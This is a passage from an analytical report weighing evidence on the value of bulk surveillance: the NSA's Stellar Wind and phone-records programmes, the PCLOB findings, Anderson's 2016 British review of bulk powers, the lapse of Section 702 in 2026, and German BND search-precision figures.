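The true rate may be somewhat higher. Headquarters had held back 28 per cent of the sampled tips because they looked unimportant, and field offices had reported no result for another 22 per cent. The analysts counted both groups as failures. Among the half with a known outcome, the success rate was 2.4 per cent. If the tips with no reported result did equally well, the rate for the whole sample would be about 1.7 per cent. However, a tip could be rated "significant" even if the FBI had not needed it. One such tip told a field office something it already knew about a person it was already investigating.

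Tips with a low success rate can still be useful. Suppose the NSA sent 10,000 tips, a made-up figure because the real one is still secret, and each took two working days to check. At a success rate of 1.2 per cent, the FBI would get 120 significant results for 20,000 days of work, or about 167 days each. That might be worthwhile to find a terrorist. But if the FBI would have found nine in ten of those results anyway, each additional result would take nearly 1,700 days, more than seven years of one agent's time. The share that the FBI would have found anyway therefore matters as much as the success rate, and the analysts did not measure it. FBI leaders concluded, partly from this study, that the programme was "of value", and told Congress so.

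A separate FBI study covered every email address that the NSA had sent between August 2004 and January 2006. By the same standard, none was significant, although many of the investigations were still open and the NSA had only just sent some of the tips. Press accounts in 2015, including one in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, said these tips came from wiretaps and that the 1.2 per cent figure covered tips from 2001 to 2004. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General contradicts both points. The NSA later let its bulk collection of internet metadata lapse without being forced to by a leak because, according to Dempsey, it had concluded that the collection was of limited value.

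Hayden told the inspector general's staff that he had always thought Stellar Wind successful. He thought the FBI had treated its tips as "something certain" when they were only "narrow threads", and that the tips had helped to establish that al-Qaeda had fewer people inside the United States than officials feared. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director (not the John Mueller of the break-even calculations), said that a low share of successful tips was no reason to dismiss a programme. He added that it is hard to measure a programme's effect without "tagging" its leads so that officials can follow each one through investigations.

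Hayden's argument has some force. If agents check many contacts of known terrorists and find few conspirators, there are probably few to find, at least among people who phone or email suspects abroad. Mueller was right about tagging too, but the missing evidence weakens the case for the programme as much as the case against it. Members of the FBI team at the NSA told investigators that the tips had identified unknown suspects, but could not name a case. None of the field agents interviewed could name an investigation in their own office in which a tip had played a significant part.

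The inspector general's staff also examined five cases that the agencies had often cited as successes. In some of them, a tip had led the FBI to do something useful. The NSA had recommended using another of the cases in briefings, but the FBI's counterterrorism division answered that the tips had played no part in that investigation. The inspector general's staff thought they might have played an indirect part. The staff concluded that the programme had been valuable in some cases but had played a "limited role" overall. They recommended that the Justice Department count the leads that field offices had to investigate and record how many led to preliminary or full investigations. This is close to the tagging that Mueller had said was missing.

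### From 54 cases to one

By June 2013, when the public learned of the programme, the NSA had been collecting phone records under Section 215 for seven years. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, first said its programmes had helped in more than 50 cases, and soon gave the number as 54. In December he said the phone records had played a role in eight events. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found only one case in which the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect.

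These numbers count different things, so the fall is less dramatic than it looks. The 54 included every case worldwide to which either the phone records or Section 702 had contributed, and only 12 involved the phone records. Alexander had also said that Section 702 contributed to more than 90 per cent of the cases. If so, at most five of the 54 could have involved the phone records without Section 702, and at least seven of the 12 involved both. The final figure of one counts only people whom the government had not known about, which is a much stricter test than Alexander's.

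Dempsey, who served on the board during its review, thought the sequence might be typical of a media storm, in which officials first react defensively and then look more carefully. He concluded that people should be as sceptical of a government defending its programme as of the programme's critics. The original claim could mislead without being false, because it grouped the phone records with a much more productive programme and so made the records seem to have helped in cases where they had played no part.

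The board's chairman described its method to a committee of Congress (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). Members of the board questioned officials from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department in classified briefings, watched a demonstration of the system, and held two public hearings. They let the agencies correct a draft of the facts about effectiveness but did not show them the conclusions. According to Dempsey, they asked for every instance in which the records had proved useful. For each of the 12 cases, they examined what the records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same result by asking phone companies about particular numbers.

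This was a generous test, because the agencies chose the cases and had an incentive to put forward their best ones. The board sorted the cases by the kind of help the records had given. Some cases fall into more than one group, so the group totals add up to 17.

| What the phone records did | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
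| Helped investigators to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

In nearly all of the seven cases in the top row, the FBI had obtained the same information on its own. In the four urgent cases, the NSA passed on numbers quickly, but none of those numbers helped to stop an attack.

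The 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway belongs in the top row. Erwin had concluded that the FBI did not need the phone records to disrupt the plot, and the board agreed. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted emails from someone in the United States who wanted advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender, Najibullah Zazi, with a national security letter and followed him from Colorado to New York. The phone records later supplied a previously unknown number for one of his associates, but the FBI already knew about the man and his link to the plot. Agents arrested the associate four months after the plot collapsed, so a faster search could hardly have made a difference.

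The case of Basaaly Moalin is the one possible exception. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab, and found an indirect connection to a number in San Diego. The FBI identified the user as Moalin and reopened an investigation of him that it had dropped several years earlier for lack of evidence. In 2013 Moalin and three others were convicted of sending money to al-Shabaab, though they were not planning an attack.

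The board doubted that even this case required bulk collection. The San Diego number was already linked to other open FBI investigations, so agents might have noticed it anyway. The search had also started from one known foreign number, and a targeted request can support that kind of search. The board accepted that ordinary methods might have been slower or less likely to find the link, but saw no sign that speed had mattered. In 2020 a federal appeals court reviewed the classified record and upheld the convictions. It found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial, and that any suggestion otherwise in officials' public statements was inconsistent with the classified record.

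The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The agencies could not show it a concrete result that had depended on the speed of a bulk search, on records older than the 18 months that phone companies must keep, or on following a chain across several companies. The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and recommended ending it.

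Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, two of the five members, disagreed with two of the twelve recommendations and with part of the analysis. They did not accept that the programme was illegal, and they opposed shutting it down outright. They also judged its value more broadly. Cook thought a tool was useful if it let investigators confirm other intelligence or rule out a threat, even if it never exposed a plot. Brand wanted to consider how useful the records might be in a future emergency as well as how useful they had been so far.

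The board had partly answered Cook's point by counting these lesser uses and finding that most of the confirming details were duplicates. Brand's point is harder to answer, because past cases cannot rule out a rare success later. But the same argument would justify keeping any programme, however long it went without results. Cook herself urged the agencies to develop measures of effectiveness and to reassess their programmes regularly.

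### Fifteen reports for $100 million

Under the USA Freedom Act, the phone companies kept the records. The NSA had to obtain a court order for a particular number or other identifier, and the companies then supplied records up to two hops away. Fourteen orders in 2018 brought in more than 434 million records about 19 million phone numbers, or about 31 million records and 1.4 million numbers per order.

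These totals are surprisingly large for a system that Congress had designed to be narrow. If everyone in a chain had the same number of contacts and none overlapped, reaching 1.4 million numbers in two hops would take nearly 1,200 contacts each. Few people phone that many others, so the chains probably ran through busy numbers such as customer helplines. Landau and Lubin, who studied the large totals of earlier years, found that the technical workings of the system explained much of their size. They thought the debate should shift from how much the NSA collected to whether the collection was useful.

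Two members of the oversight board, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, wrote in the 2020 PCLOB report that the system had cost more than $100 million over three years of operation. The NSA cited its records in 15 intelligence reports, two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. That is about $6.7 million per report, and $50 million per report with new information. Both figures are minimums, because they leave out the time FBI agents spent on the reports and any loss of privacy.

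The averages also hide a difference in usefulness between the two unique reports. After one, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other concerned a phone number and led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation, whose outcome is not public. If only the second report counts, the programme produced one lead for $100 million.

Much of the money probably went on building the system and repairing its faults, and the NSA would have spent it whether analysts wrote 15 reports or 30. One more report might therefore have cost little. The $6.7 million average is relevant to deciding whether to keep the whole system, but it would be a bad guide to whether analysts should run one more search.

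Cost per report is a misleading way to compare the system with its predecessor. Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze noted in the same PCLOB report that the bulk programme produced 277 reports in three years, between 2006 and 2009. If it cost $100 million a year, as John Mueller estimated, each report cost about $1.1 million, a sixth of the figure for the later system. Yet in seven years the bulk programme arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, at a cost of about $700 million on the same estimate. The estimate is rough and probably too high, but halving it would not change the contrast. Most of the 277 reports may have been accurate but contained little that the FBI needed.

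Bamzai and Nitze doubted that the two systems can be compared. In 2012 the NSA approved about 300 search terms for the bulk store, while in 2018 its analysts ran 164,682 terms associated with Americans against NSA data. The second number is inflated, since many of the terms would never have returned a phone record from the new system, but they thought the gap was too large for overcounting to explain. They suggested that the law might have made the records less useful while adding to the privacy concerns it was meant to reduce. They could not tell how much of the drop in reports was due to changes in technology.

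The system ended because its data was unreliable. In 2018 the NSA deleted the system's records, except a few cited in its reports, because it could not separate those it was entitled to have from the rest. Felten and LeBlanc saw no sign that the causes of the errors would go away. In August 2019 the director of national intelligence told senators that the NSA had suspended the programme after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and data. He still supported renewing the legal power behind it, which later expired.

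### Why the yield was low

Landau and Lubin's main explanation is that terrorist groups and their communications had changed since the NSA built the programme. In 2001 al-Qaeda had a central organisation, almost like a company, whose members abroad might phone members in the United States. Islamic State, which later became the main concern, recruited much more diffusely. Terrorists had also moved to internet applications, whose messages do not appear in a phone company's call records. The NSA and the FBI both told the oversight board that communications had changed in this way.

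Landau and Lubin argue that these changes had already removed most of the programme's value when Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in 2015, and that Congress failed to notice. This fits the drop from 277 reports to 15, but it cannot explain the results of Stellar Wind. Only 1.2 per cent of its tips were significant from 2001 to 2005, when people still made ordinary phone calls and smartphones were rare, so something else must have kept the yield low from the start.

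Overlap with other sources is the most likely explanation. The FBI could already obtain a suspect's phone records with a subpoena or a national security letter, and it did so in most of the cases that the board reviewed. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, FBI lawyers had to check whether any phone number in an application for a surveillance warrant had also appeared in a Stellar Wind report. Julie Thomas, one of the lawyers in charge, said that when one had, the FBI nearly always had the number in its own files already. These phone numbers are not a representative sample of all the tips, because the FBI seeks warrants on people it already suspects, but they suggest that investigators were least likely to need the tips that mattered most.

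In the last stage, the main problem was bad data from the phone companies. The errors forced the NSA to throw away records and stop collecting, but no one has shown that they caused it to miss a plot. The earlier bulk programme had different technical problems. In 2009 a surveillance court judge found that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow the court's rules, and the agency explained that no single person understood the whole system. These problems raised the programme's cost and lowered trust in it, but they probably had little effect on how many terrorists the records could reveal.

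Which explanation is right affects what an agency should do next. If changing technology was the main cause, a system that covered internet messages might succeed where phone records failed. If overlap was the main cause, covering more kinds of message would mostly bring in more duplicates. The Stellar Wind figures, which date from before the technology changed, suggest that overlap was the main cause. Bamzai and Nitze thought a system covering internet messages might succeed and wanted lawmakers to explore it. They read Felten and LeBlanc as ruling out any better result from a wider system that follows several hops, and replied that nobody could know that from the available evidence. Felten and LeBlanc did see continuing value in a suspect's direct contacts, and in further hops when analysts have a specific reason to follow them.

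### Why the findings do not settle the case for foreign interception

The NSA collected the phone records only to find terrorists, and they contained only metadata about calls with at least one end in the United States. Evidence from them therefore does not show what an agency gains by intercepting foreign cables, where it also reads content and serves diplomats and armed forces. The phone records were redundant because they overlapped with other sources, but that overlap depended on the FBI's powers at home, which an agency working in a hostile country does not have.

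Foreign interception also deserves more credit in these cases than the domestic store of phone records. The subway investigation began with emails to a courier in Pakistan, and surveillance of an extremist in Yemen revealed the plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange. The NSA found Moalin by tracking a number in Somalia. In each case the agency was watching a known foreign target, so these are successes for targeted interception and don't show whether bulk interception abroad would have added anything.

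Anderson, who reviewed Britain's bulk powers in 2016 and found more value in them, was careful not to cast doubt on the American board's conclusions. Landau and Lubin explain that the British powers cover all metadata, not just calls and texts, and that Britain faces a different terrorist threat, which leads its agencies to use the data on a different scale.

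## Interception of foreign communications: the British review and the American comparison

In the spring of 2016 the British government was taking a new surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Bill, through Parliament. The Labour opposition and civil liberties groups wanted proof that the agencies needed the bill's bulk powers. The government asked Anderson, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine the evidence that the powers produced results, known as the "operational case". He reported that August and reached almost the opposite conclusion to the American board's on phone records.

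### How the review worked

Anderson chose three advisers who held high security clearance. Robert Nowill had been a technology director at GCHQ, and Gordon Meldrum had run intelligence at the National Crime Agency, which uses the agencies' reports. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had challenged secret evidence on behalf of suspects. They examined about 60 case studies from GCHQ, MI5 (the domestic security service) and MI6 (the foreign intelligence service). They also questioned about 85 officials, watched analysts at work, and checked what they heard against intelligence reports written at the time.

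Anderson also asked for the agencies' internal papers on how useful the powers were, including any that hurt their case. The agencies handed over a large quantity of unredacted papers, some of which recorded failures. They are better evidence than testimony in one respect, because officials had written many of them for each other and not to persuade an outsider.

He put the burden of proof on the agencies and asked, for each case, whether the power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting on it, and whether a less intrusive method could have produced the same result. The first test is fairly easy to pass. Several of the American phone-record cases might have passed it, but most of them would have failed the second.

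Only two of the four powers the bill covered involve collecting communications, or records about them, in bulk. The other two concern bulk personal datasets, which are lists of people, and "equipment interference", the official term for hacking.

| Power | What the agencies obtain | Use at the time of the review | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Content and metadata from cables and other links, mainly foreign | Contributed to just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports | Proven |
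| Bulk acquisition | Metadata that phone and internet companies hand over | Contributed to about 5 per cent of GCHQ's reports; MI5 applied to search it 20,042 times in 2015 | Proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | Passport registers, electoral rolls, travel records and similar lists | Open to about 80 per cent of MI6 staff working on operations | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | Data from hacking many devices abroad | Never used | Distinct case, not yet proven |

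The figure for bulk interception needs careful interpretation because GCHQ intercepts in two ways. In the strong-selector process, equipment compares the traffic on chosen links with a list of phone numbers, email addresses and similar terms, almost in real time, and discards whatever does not match. British law calls this bulk interception because the system briefly holds a copy of everything on the link, but it counts as targeted collection under the National Academies committee's definition. In the complex-query process, GCHQ filters a much smaller number of links by general rules, keeps what passes, including data about people who are not targets, and then searches it with combinations of three or four criteria.

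Anderson confirmed that both processes contributed significantly, but GCHQ would not let him publish how much each supplied. If most of the reports came from strong selectors, "just under half" would mainly measure the value of targeted collection. GCHQ told his team that it relied on the complex-query process to answer questions about an incident while it was happening.

In 2015, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was surprised to learn that the main value of bulk interception lay in metadata, not in reading messages. Yet two thirds of GCHQ's highest-grade reports from intercepted material used content. Both can be true if analysts mostly use metadata to find the right person and content to learn what that person intends. None of the 13 interception cases the review examined relied on content alone.

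### Three cases and what the bulk data added

In 2015 GCHQ was following people it knew were plotting terrorist acts in Britain. Analysts searched stored metadata for new phones they might be using, found one, and traced its contacts. They combined the results with records from phone companies and identified a group preparing an attack. Reading the group's messages and using more targeted methods showed that it had almost finished preparing. The police broke up the plot hours before the planned attack.

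The agencies found the phones in the bulk data, where no single phone looked suspicious but the pattern of contact among them did. A filter set to the plotters' old numbers would have recorded a new phone only when it called one of those numbers, and would have missed its other contacts. Anderson accepted that the agencies had no other leads. His published summary does not explain why watching the known plotters could not have led to the rest of the group, presumably because the explanation is secret.

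A kidnapping in Afghanistan is easier to assess. An armed group had taken several people captive, and about 50 GCHQ staff worked around the clock to support the search. They used bulk metadata to learn about the group and located the hostages within 72 hours. The kidnappers' intercepted conversations then showed that the hostages were in imminent danger. The prime minister authorised a rescue, and British forces freed them.

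GCHQ told the review that it usually begins a hostage case with no existing intelligence, so it has no selector to filter by. Once analysts had found the phones, they were listening to known targets, so Anderson asked why GCHQ could not then have switched to a targeted warrant. GCHQ answered that targeted interception was impracticable in some places, that foreign phone companies might refuse or take too long, and that internet messages split into packets that travel by different routes. Anderson concluded that without bulk interception one or more hostages would very probably have died before anyone could attempt a rescue. The substitutes that made the American phone records redundant were not available here, because no one can subpoena a kidnapper's phone company in a war zone.

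In the cyber-defence case, a criminal gang abroad had placed sophisticated malware on a nationally important British computer network. Banks had already identified the malware as a threat. GCHQ searched its bulk data for traces of the malware, measured how far it had spread, and found the computers that the gang used to control it. The agency warned the network's users, checked whether their defences worked, and gave the police information that led to arrests.

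In this case the bulk data added scale and early warning. A commercial security company sees only its own customers' machines, and GCHQ estimated that 60 per cent of the victims it identified did not know they had been attacked. But this was close to targeted collection, because analysts were looking for a known piece of software. A filter could have picked out the same traces as they crossed the cable, though only from the day someone wrote it, while stored data could also show which machines the gang had reached before then. The intrusion on privacy seems small, and Anderson thought it little more than theoretical in searches for malware.

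GCHQ also said that, of the cyberattacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016, 95 per cent were found only through bulk data. The figure does not show what share of all attacks went undetected, or how many victims would soon have discovered the attacks themselves.

In other cases the main gain was time. After terrorist attacks in France, GCHQ sorted about 1,600 phone numbers, email addresses and other leads to see which needed urgent attention. Asking foreign companies about the leads one at a time could have taken many months. The review does not report how many of the leads mattered, but the work did identify other extremists in Syria whom the agencies suspected of planning attacks on the West.

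### Why the American telephone result did not carry over

Opponents of the bill often cited the American board's finding that phone records had shown minimal value. Anderson accepted the finding but thought it applied to a different kind of programme. The nearest British equivalent was bulk acquisition, not interception, and he saw large differences even there.

The American programme covered only telephone calls, without location data, while the British power could take in emails, texts and locations. American officials told reporters in 2014 that the NSA was collecting only 20 to 30 per cent of the country's call records, partly because people had moved to mobile phones. NSA analysts could only trace contacts from a suspect number, but British analysts could run more complex searches and match the results with other data. In 2012 the NSA traced contacts from about 300 numbers. In 2015,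 141,251 phone numbers and other identifiers that GCHQ drew from its acquired data contributed directly to intelligence reports, although the British agencies kept records for 12 months and the NSA kept them for five years.

These differences justify assessing the British power separately, but they do not establish its value. Heavy use shows that analysts find a tool convenient, but they might have managed without it. The poor American yield most likely resulted from overlap with other sources, which also exists inside Britain. A separate law required companies there to keep customers' records, and MI5 could request the records of one phone at a time.

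Anderson therefore pressed MI5 on why individual requests were not enough. MI5 answered that a single store let an analyst search every company's records at once, in hours instead of days, and the same point appears in internal MI5 papers. Anderson gave the example of the failed attacks in London and the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007, when MI5 had to learn quickly who was responsible and whether they had more attacks planned. The American board had found no case in which speed mattered. This is the main factual difference between the two reviews, probably partly because Britain had more live plots at home.

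MI5's managers also admitted that they would always find the resources once a threat called for action, and would use other means if they had no bulk data. They claimed that these would be slower, more expensive and often more intrusive, but could not say by how much. GCHQ said that it used acquired data across its work, but gave the review only one case study as an example.

Anderson expected the advantage of a single store to shrink if engineers built a system that could search several companies' databases as if they were one. He also repeated the FBI director's prediction that the narrower American phone-records system introduced in 2015 would work at least as well as the old one. That system produced 15 intelligence reports and cost $100 million, so agencies' forecasts deserve less weight than their past results.

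The case for bulk hacking consisted almost entirely of forecasts. In 2016 about half of internet traffic was encrypted, as were all emails from the major providers, and GCHQ expected to rely more on taking data directly from devices. Hacking under narrower powers already contributed to about a fifth of GCHQ's reports. The review examined two real operations against extremists in Syria, which GCHQ had carried out under the narrower powers, and several hypothetical scenarios. It also examined a paper reporting a lack of success in one field, and examples of operations that had made the target's computer fail. Anderson thought that only bulk hacking would work in some future situations, but he urged very considerable caution.

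He thought encryption was slowly reducing the value of bulk interception too, except in cyber defence. He compared his findings, which describe the agencies' work up to 2016, to an old-fashioned snapshot that would fade.

### Liberty's objections

The civil liberties group Liberty, which had given the review a detailed submission, published a critique within days of the report. Liberty (2016) complained that two of the three advisers had held senior posts in the agencies or the police, and that Anderson had written a year earlier that he had "not the slightest doubt" about the value of bulk interception. It also objected to the timetable, which gave Anderson two months to assess four powers. The American board had taken at least six months to assess one.

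Security clearance takes four to six months, so a short review could only use advisers who already had it. Anderson also wanted someone who knew GCHQ's systems well enough to challenge its engineers. These are fair reasons for the choice of advisers, but the concern about their independence remains. The government set the timetable, and a longer review could have given independent experts time to get clearance.

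Liberty also argued that the review had judged the powers on the agencies' terms. The agencies supplied the case studies and wrote the classification of intelligence work that Anderson used to judge usefulness. He had asked them for the classification because he found the government's own categories incoherent. He agreed that a few success stories could not prove a power's overall value, so he had also asked for internal papers and examples of failure.

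The American experience suggests that favourable selection cannot fully explain Anderson's verdict. American agencies also chose the cases they showed to the oversight board, and the board still found almost nothing in them. An agency with a useless programme has trouble finding good examples even when it picks them itself. But selected successes do not show how often a programme succeeds, and the British agencies had not measured that. Their managers said that an analyst whose search failed would keep searching until something worked, which makes failures hard to count. Anderson suspected that the agencies found the value of bulk interception so obvious that they saw no need to assess it.

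Liberty's main legal complaint was that usefulness is a weaker test than necessity. The opposition had asked for a review of necessity, and a minister had agreed in writing, but the terms of reference did not include the word. Liberty read European human rights law as requiring secret surveillance to be strictly necessary for obtaining vital intelligence in a particular operation. Anderson left that legal question open and avoided the word "necessity" because it might imply a judgement about proportionality, which the government had reserved for Parliament. He did ask whether other methods would have worked, and found that in the great majority of the cases they could not have matched what the bulk powers contributed.

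The most important technical objection came from Liberty, which complained that the only alternative Anderson had considered was warrants served on phone and internet companies. Liberty proposed that GCHQ should keep tapping cables but filter the traffic before storing it. Anderson had noticed that this resembled GCHQ's strong-selector process, and wondered whether Liberty objected to that process at all. The real disagreement is therefore about the complex-query process and the store of metadata.

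In one of Anderson's cases, from 2013, analysts found an unknown email account in contact with an extremist in Syria suspected of planning attacks. Liberty had argued that targeted collection would have been enough to trace the contact. Anderson replied that the extremists were switching between means of communication to hide, a detail the government had not published, and that tracing contacts from known accounts would have missed the new one. He thought it very unlikely that GCHQ would have found it without bulk interception. If he is right, filtering before storage can replace bulk collection when an agency already has a good list of selectors, but it is much less useful against people who keep changing them.

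Liberty was concerned that nobody had analysed what the alternatives would cost, and Anderson agreed that he could reach no firm conclusion about cost. He had no evidence on whether the government would do more good by spending the money on protecting likely targets or training armed police. He also pointed out that a parliamentary committee had strongly rejected an earlier Home Office attempt to put a price on lives saved and abuse rings broken up. His reasons for leaving costs out are respectable, but his findings don't show whether bulk interception is worth its budget.

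According to Just Security's *The UK Snooper’s Charter and the Anderson Report on Bulk Powers*, the Open Rights Group said the review presented "only one side of the story". The article also reports the shadow home secretary's complaint that the government had not accepted Anderson's one recommendation, a panel of independent technologists to advise the new oversight body. Parliament later wrote the panel into the law.

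### What software cannot replace

Liberty proposed better filters, but the National Academies committee found that no software can fully replace bulk collection for questions about the past. The committee did identify partial substitutes. The records may be in the agency's own targeted files, or phone and internet companies may hold them, if the companies keep them long enough and the agency can get them in time. Informants and other intelligence sources may fill some of the gap, although the committee did not investigate how much. It also warned that these substitutes may raise privacy problems of their own.

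Anderson wrote that the committee "had no doubt that bulk collection was useful". That is accurate if "useful" means able to supply information that nothing else can. But the committee was not asked to judge value. Its reasoning, which would also apply to keeping a recording of every conversation in the country, does not show how often an agency needs such information or how much the information is worth.

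William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, told Parliament that bulk collection overwhelms analysts with data, and he wanted agencies to pick out meaningful traffic as early as possible. David Pepper, a former director of GCHQ, replied that collecting only on known targets would make it impossible to trace a new threat's past contacts. Having seen GCHQ's filters in use, Anderson agreed with Pepper that its methods worked. But he accepted Binney's central point that intelligence work goes better when agencies cut the volume of material quickly.

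### Other European judgements of usefulness

Britain's Interception of Communications Commissioner, a retired senior judge whose inspectors audited GCHQ, had reached a similar conclusion in 2014. After a detailed technical investigation, he reported that the agencies had no other reasonable way to obtain the foreign communications they needed. He had full access to secret material, but his main job was to check that the agencies obeyed the law.

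Researchers without such access were less impressed. SURVEILLE, an EU-funded project, scored surveillance methods for usability, ethics and effects on rights. It rated mass electronic surveillance as medium for usability and traditional methods that do not rely on technology as clearly higher. Anderson gave these scores little weight because the researchers themselves described their method as educated guesswork.

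Denmark offers evidence from actual use, though of a different power. Until it repealed the law in 2014, it required internet companies to keep records of their customers' connections. Anderson told a parliamentary committee, in evidence that Liberty quotes, that one of the stated reasons for the repeal was that the police had not found the records as useful as they had hoped. The law was bulk only in the broad sense, because the companies held the records, and it served domestic police work, where officers have other ways to investigate. The result resembles the American experience with phone records more than GCHQ's experience abroad.

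### Section 702, the targeted comparator

In July 2014, six months after its report on the phone records, the American oversight board assessed Section 702, the power to collect chosen foreigners' communications from American companies. This assessment was much more positive. According to Anderson, the board found that the programme had helped to uncover previously unknown plots against the United States and other countries, and had taught the government much about how terrorist groups were organised. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism included information from the programme, and the share had risen every year.

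The same board condemned the phone records programme and praised the Section 702 programme within a few months, so its verdict on the phone records did not come from a general hostility to surveillance. The board was not surprised by Section 702's high yield, because the NSA picks each target for a reason. It also credited the programme's flexibility, since analysts can quickly begin monitoring a new target, even one who is not a suspect.

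Anderson used this finding to support British bulk interception because GCHQ's strong-selector process works much like Section 702. The comparison is sound, but it also helps his critics. If Section 702 succeeds because analysts choose the targets first, its success is evidence for selecting targets, not for storing the communications of people nobody has chosen.

More recent official claims are larger but harder to interpret. *The Restoration of FISA Section 702 and the Warrant Dispute*, which the anoni.net community published in December 2026, cites an estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. It also repeats the government's statement that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, relies on information from the programme. This figure measures how much the brief draws on Section 702, not what it would lack without the programme. An item may count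 even if the programme only confirmed something that other sources had already established.

Critics mostly object to how the programme treats Americans' messages. In *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, written for EFF, McKinney (2026) wrote that it routinely collects Americans' emails, messages and calls without a warrant. The FBI and other agencies can then search the collected data for a particular American. EFF and more than 25 other groups want a court to approve such searches first. Evidence that monitoring foreigners abroad is valuable does not answer these critics, because the agencies could continue that monitoring if searches for Americans required a warrant. An evaluator would need separate evidence of what the searches for Americans have produced.

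The FBI may be able to supply some evidence. Its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop of about 94 per cent. If those searches often led to important discoveries, the bureau should be able to show what it lost.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that many see the programme as vital against terrorists and foreign spies, and that attempts to extend it temporarily had failed with opposition from both parties. Lawmakers had long warned of the risks of a lapse, but CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted a debate over what a lapse would mean.

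So far the lapse has not stopped the collection. The surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and the law lets the NSA continue and requires companies to hand over data until it expires. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the certification expires on 17 March 2027. The months since June therefore do not show what the country would lose without Section 702, and there is no public evidence that the lapse has caused a missed threat or other intelligence loss.

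In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. Members of both parties wanted to act before the new Congress took office, and one Republican senator spoke of adding the renewal to the annual defence bill. EFF and its allies opposed that route because it would allow too little debate. By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include it. If Congress does nothing and the court approves no new certification, collection under Section 702 will have to stop in March. The agencies could then compare their reporting from before and after the stop.

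## What share of intercepts proves relevant: the German figures

GCHQ would not let Anderson publish how much of its reporting came from precise selectors and how much from broader searches. Germany offers a partial answer, because its parliament has published, for one kind of interception, how many communications matched a search term and how many of those the foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), judged relevant. The share judged relevant, called the precision of the search, was about 0.03 per cent in 2012, or one item in 3,000. That average combines searches that worked fairly well with one that brought in hundreds of thousands of useless messages.

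### How the BND searches

The figures cover international traffic involving people in Germany, which the BND may search under the G 10 law. The law allows searches only for listed dangers, such as terrorism and the illegal arms trade, and they may cover no more than 20 per cent of a transmission route's capacity. The interior ministry orders the searches. The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services, must agree to the choice of international connections, and a separate G 10 Commission decides whether the search terms are lawful and necessary.

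The Federal Administrative Court described the steps in *Feststellungsklage gegen die Überwachung des E-Mail-Verkehrs im Rahmen der strategischen Fernmeldeüberwachung* (2016). The BND receives a copy of the traffic on a route, and its equipment immediately deletes messages exchanged entirely within Germany. Software compares the rest with the approved terms. Staff then check the matches, or hits, and delete those of no intelligence value.

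The panel's report for 2022, *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2024), describes two types of search terms. Formal terms are identifiers such as phone numbers, email addresses and handset serial numbers. Content terms are words, such as the names of particular military goods. Formal terms work much like GCHQ's strong selectors, except that they must not target a line in Germany or one that a German regularly uses abroad.

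### The 2012 results

The figures for 2012 come from the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2013).

| Danger | Search terms, first half of year | Of which content terms | Hits in 2012 | Relevant | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 1,164 | 76 | 1,804 | 137 | 7.6% |
| Arms and proliferation | 13,023 | 1,432 | 849,497 | 107 | 0.013% |
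| People smuggling | 282 | 0 | 390 | 44 | 11% |
| Total | 14,469 | 1,508 | 851,691 | 288 | 0.03% |

The arms search produced 99.7 per cent of the hits, so the total mostly reflects that search. The other two searches together produced 2,194 hits, of which 181, or about 8 per cent, were relevant.

The panel did not publish which terms produced which hits, but the content terms are the most likely cause of the difference. The smuggling search used none and had the highest precision. The arms search used 1,432 in each half of the year, while the terrorism search never used more than 88. The choice of terms probably mattered as well as their number. Each content term brought in about 22 hits during the year in the terrorism search if content terms produced all of its hits, and nearly 600 in the arms search if they produced most of its hits.

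As traffic grows, a search for a word returns more irrelevant messages, but a search for an address does not. Suppose an arms dealer sends 500 messages a year over a monitored route, and 25 of them concern illegal sales. A search for the dealer's address has a precision of 5 per cent. Suppose also that the name of a machine part appears in one email in 100,000, and the route carries 100 million emails a year. A search for the name finds 1,000 messages. If five concern illegal sales, the precision is 0.5 per cent. If traffic doubles because more people send ordinary email, the search for the name finds 2,000 messages and its precision halves, while the results for the address stay the same.

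The names of goods make especially poor search terms because many goods have legitimate uses. The law covers illegal trade in software and technology as well as weapons, and an honest factory may order the same equipment as a secret weapons programme. Searching by address avoids this problem because, as with Section 702, someone has already chosen whose messages to look for. But it rarely uncovers a buyer whom nobody suspects, while searching for a product by name might.

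### The peak of 2010

The number of hits in 2010 was far higher. The panel's report for that year, which the Bundestag published in February 2012, lists about 37 million hits, 213 of them relevant. The table combines the searches for each year, but the 2009 figures cover only terrorism and arms.

| Year | Hits | Relevant | One relevant item in |
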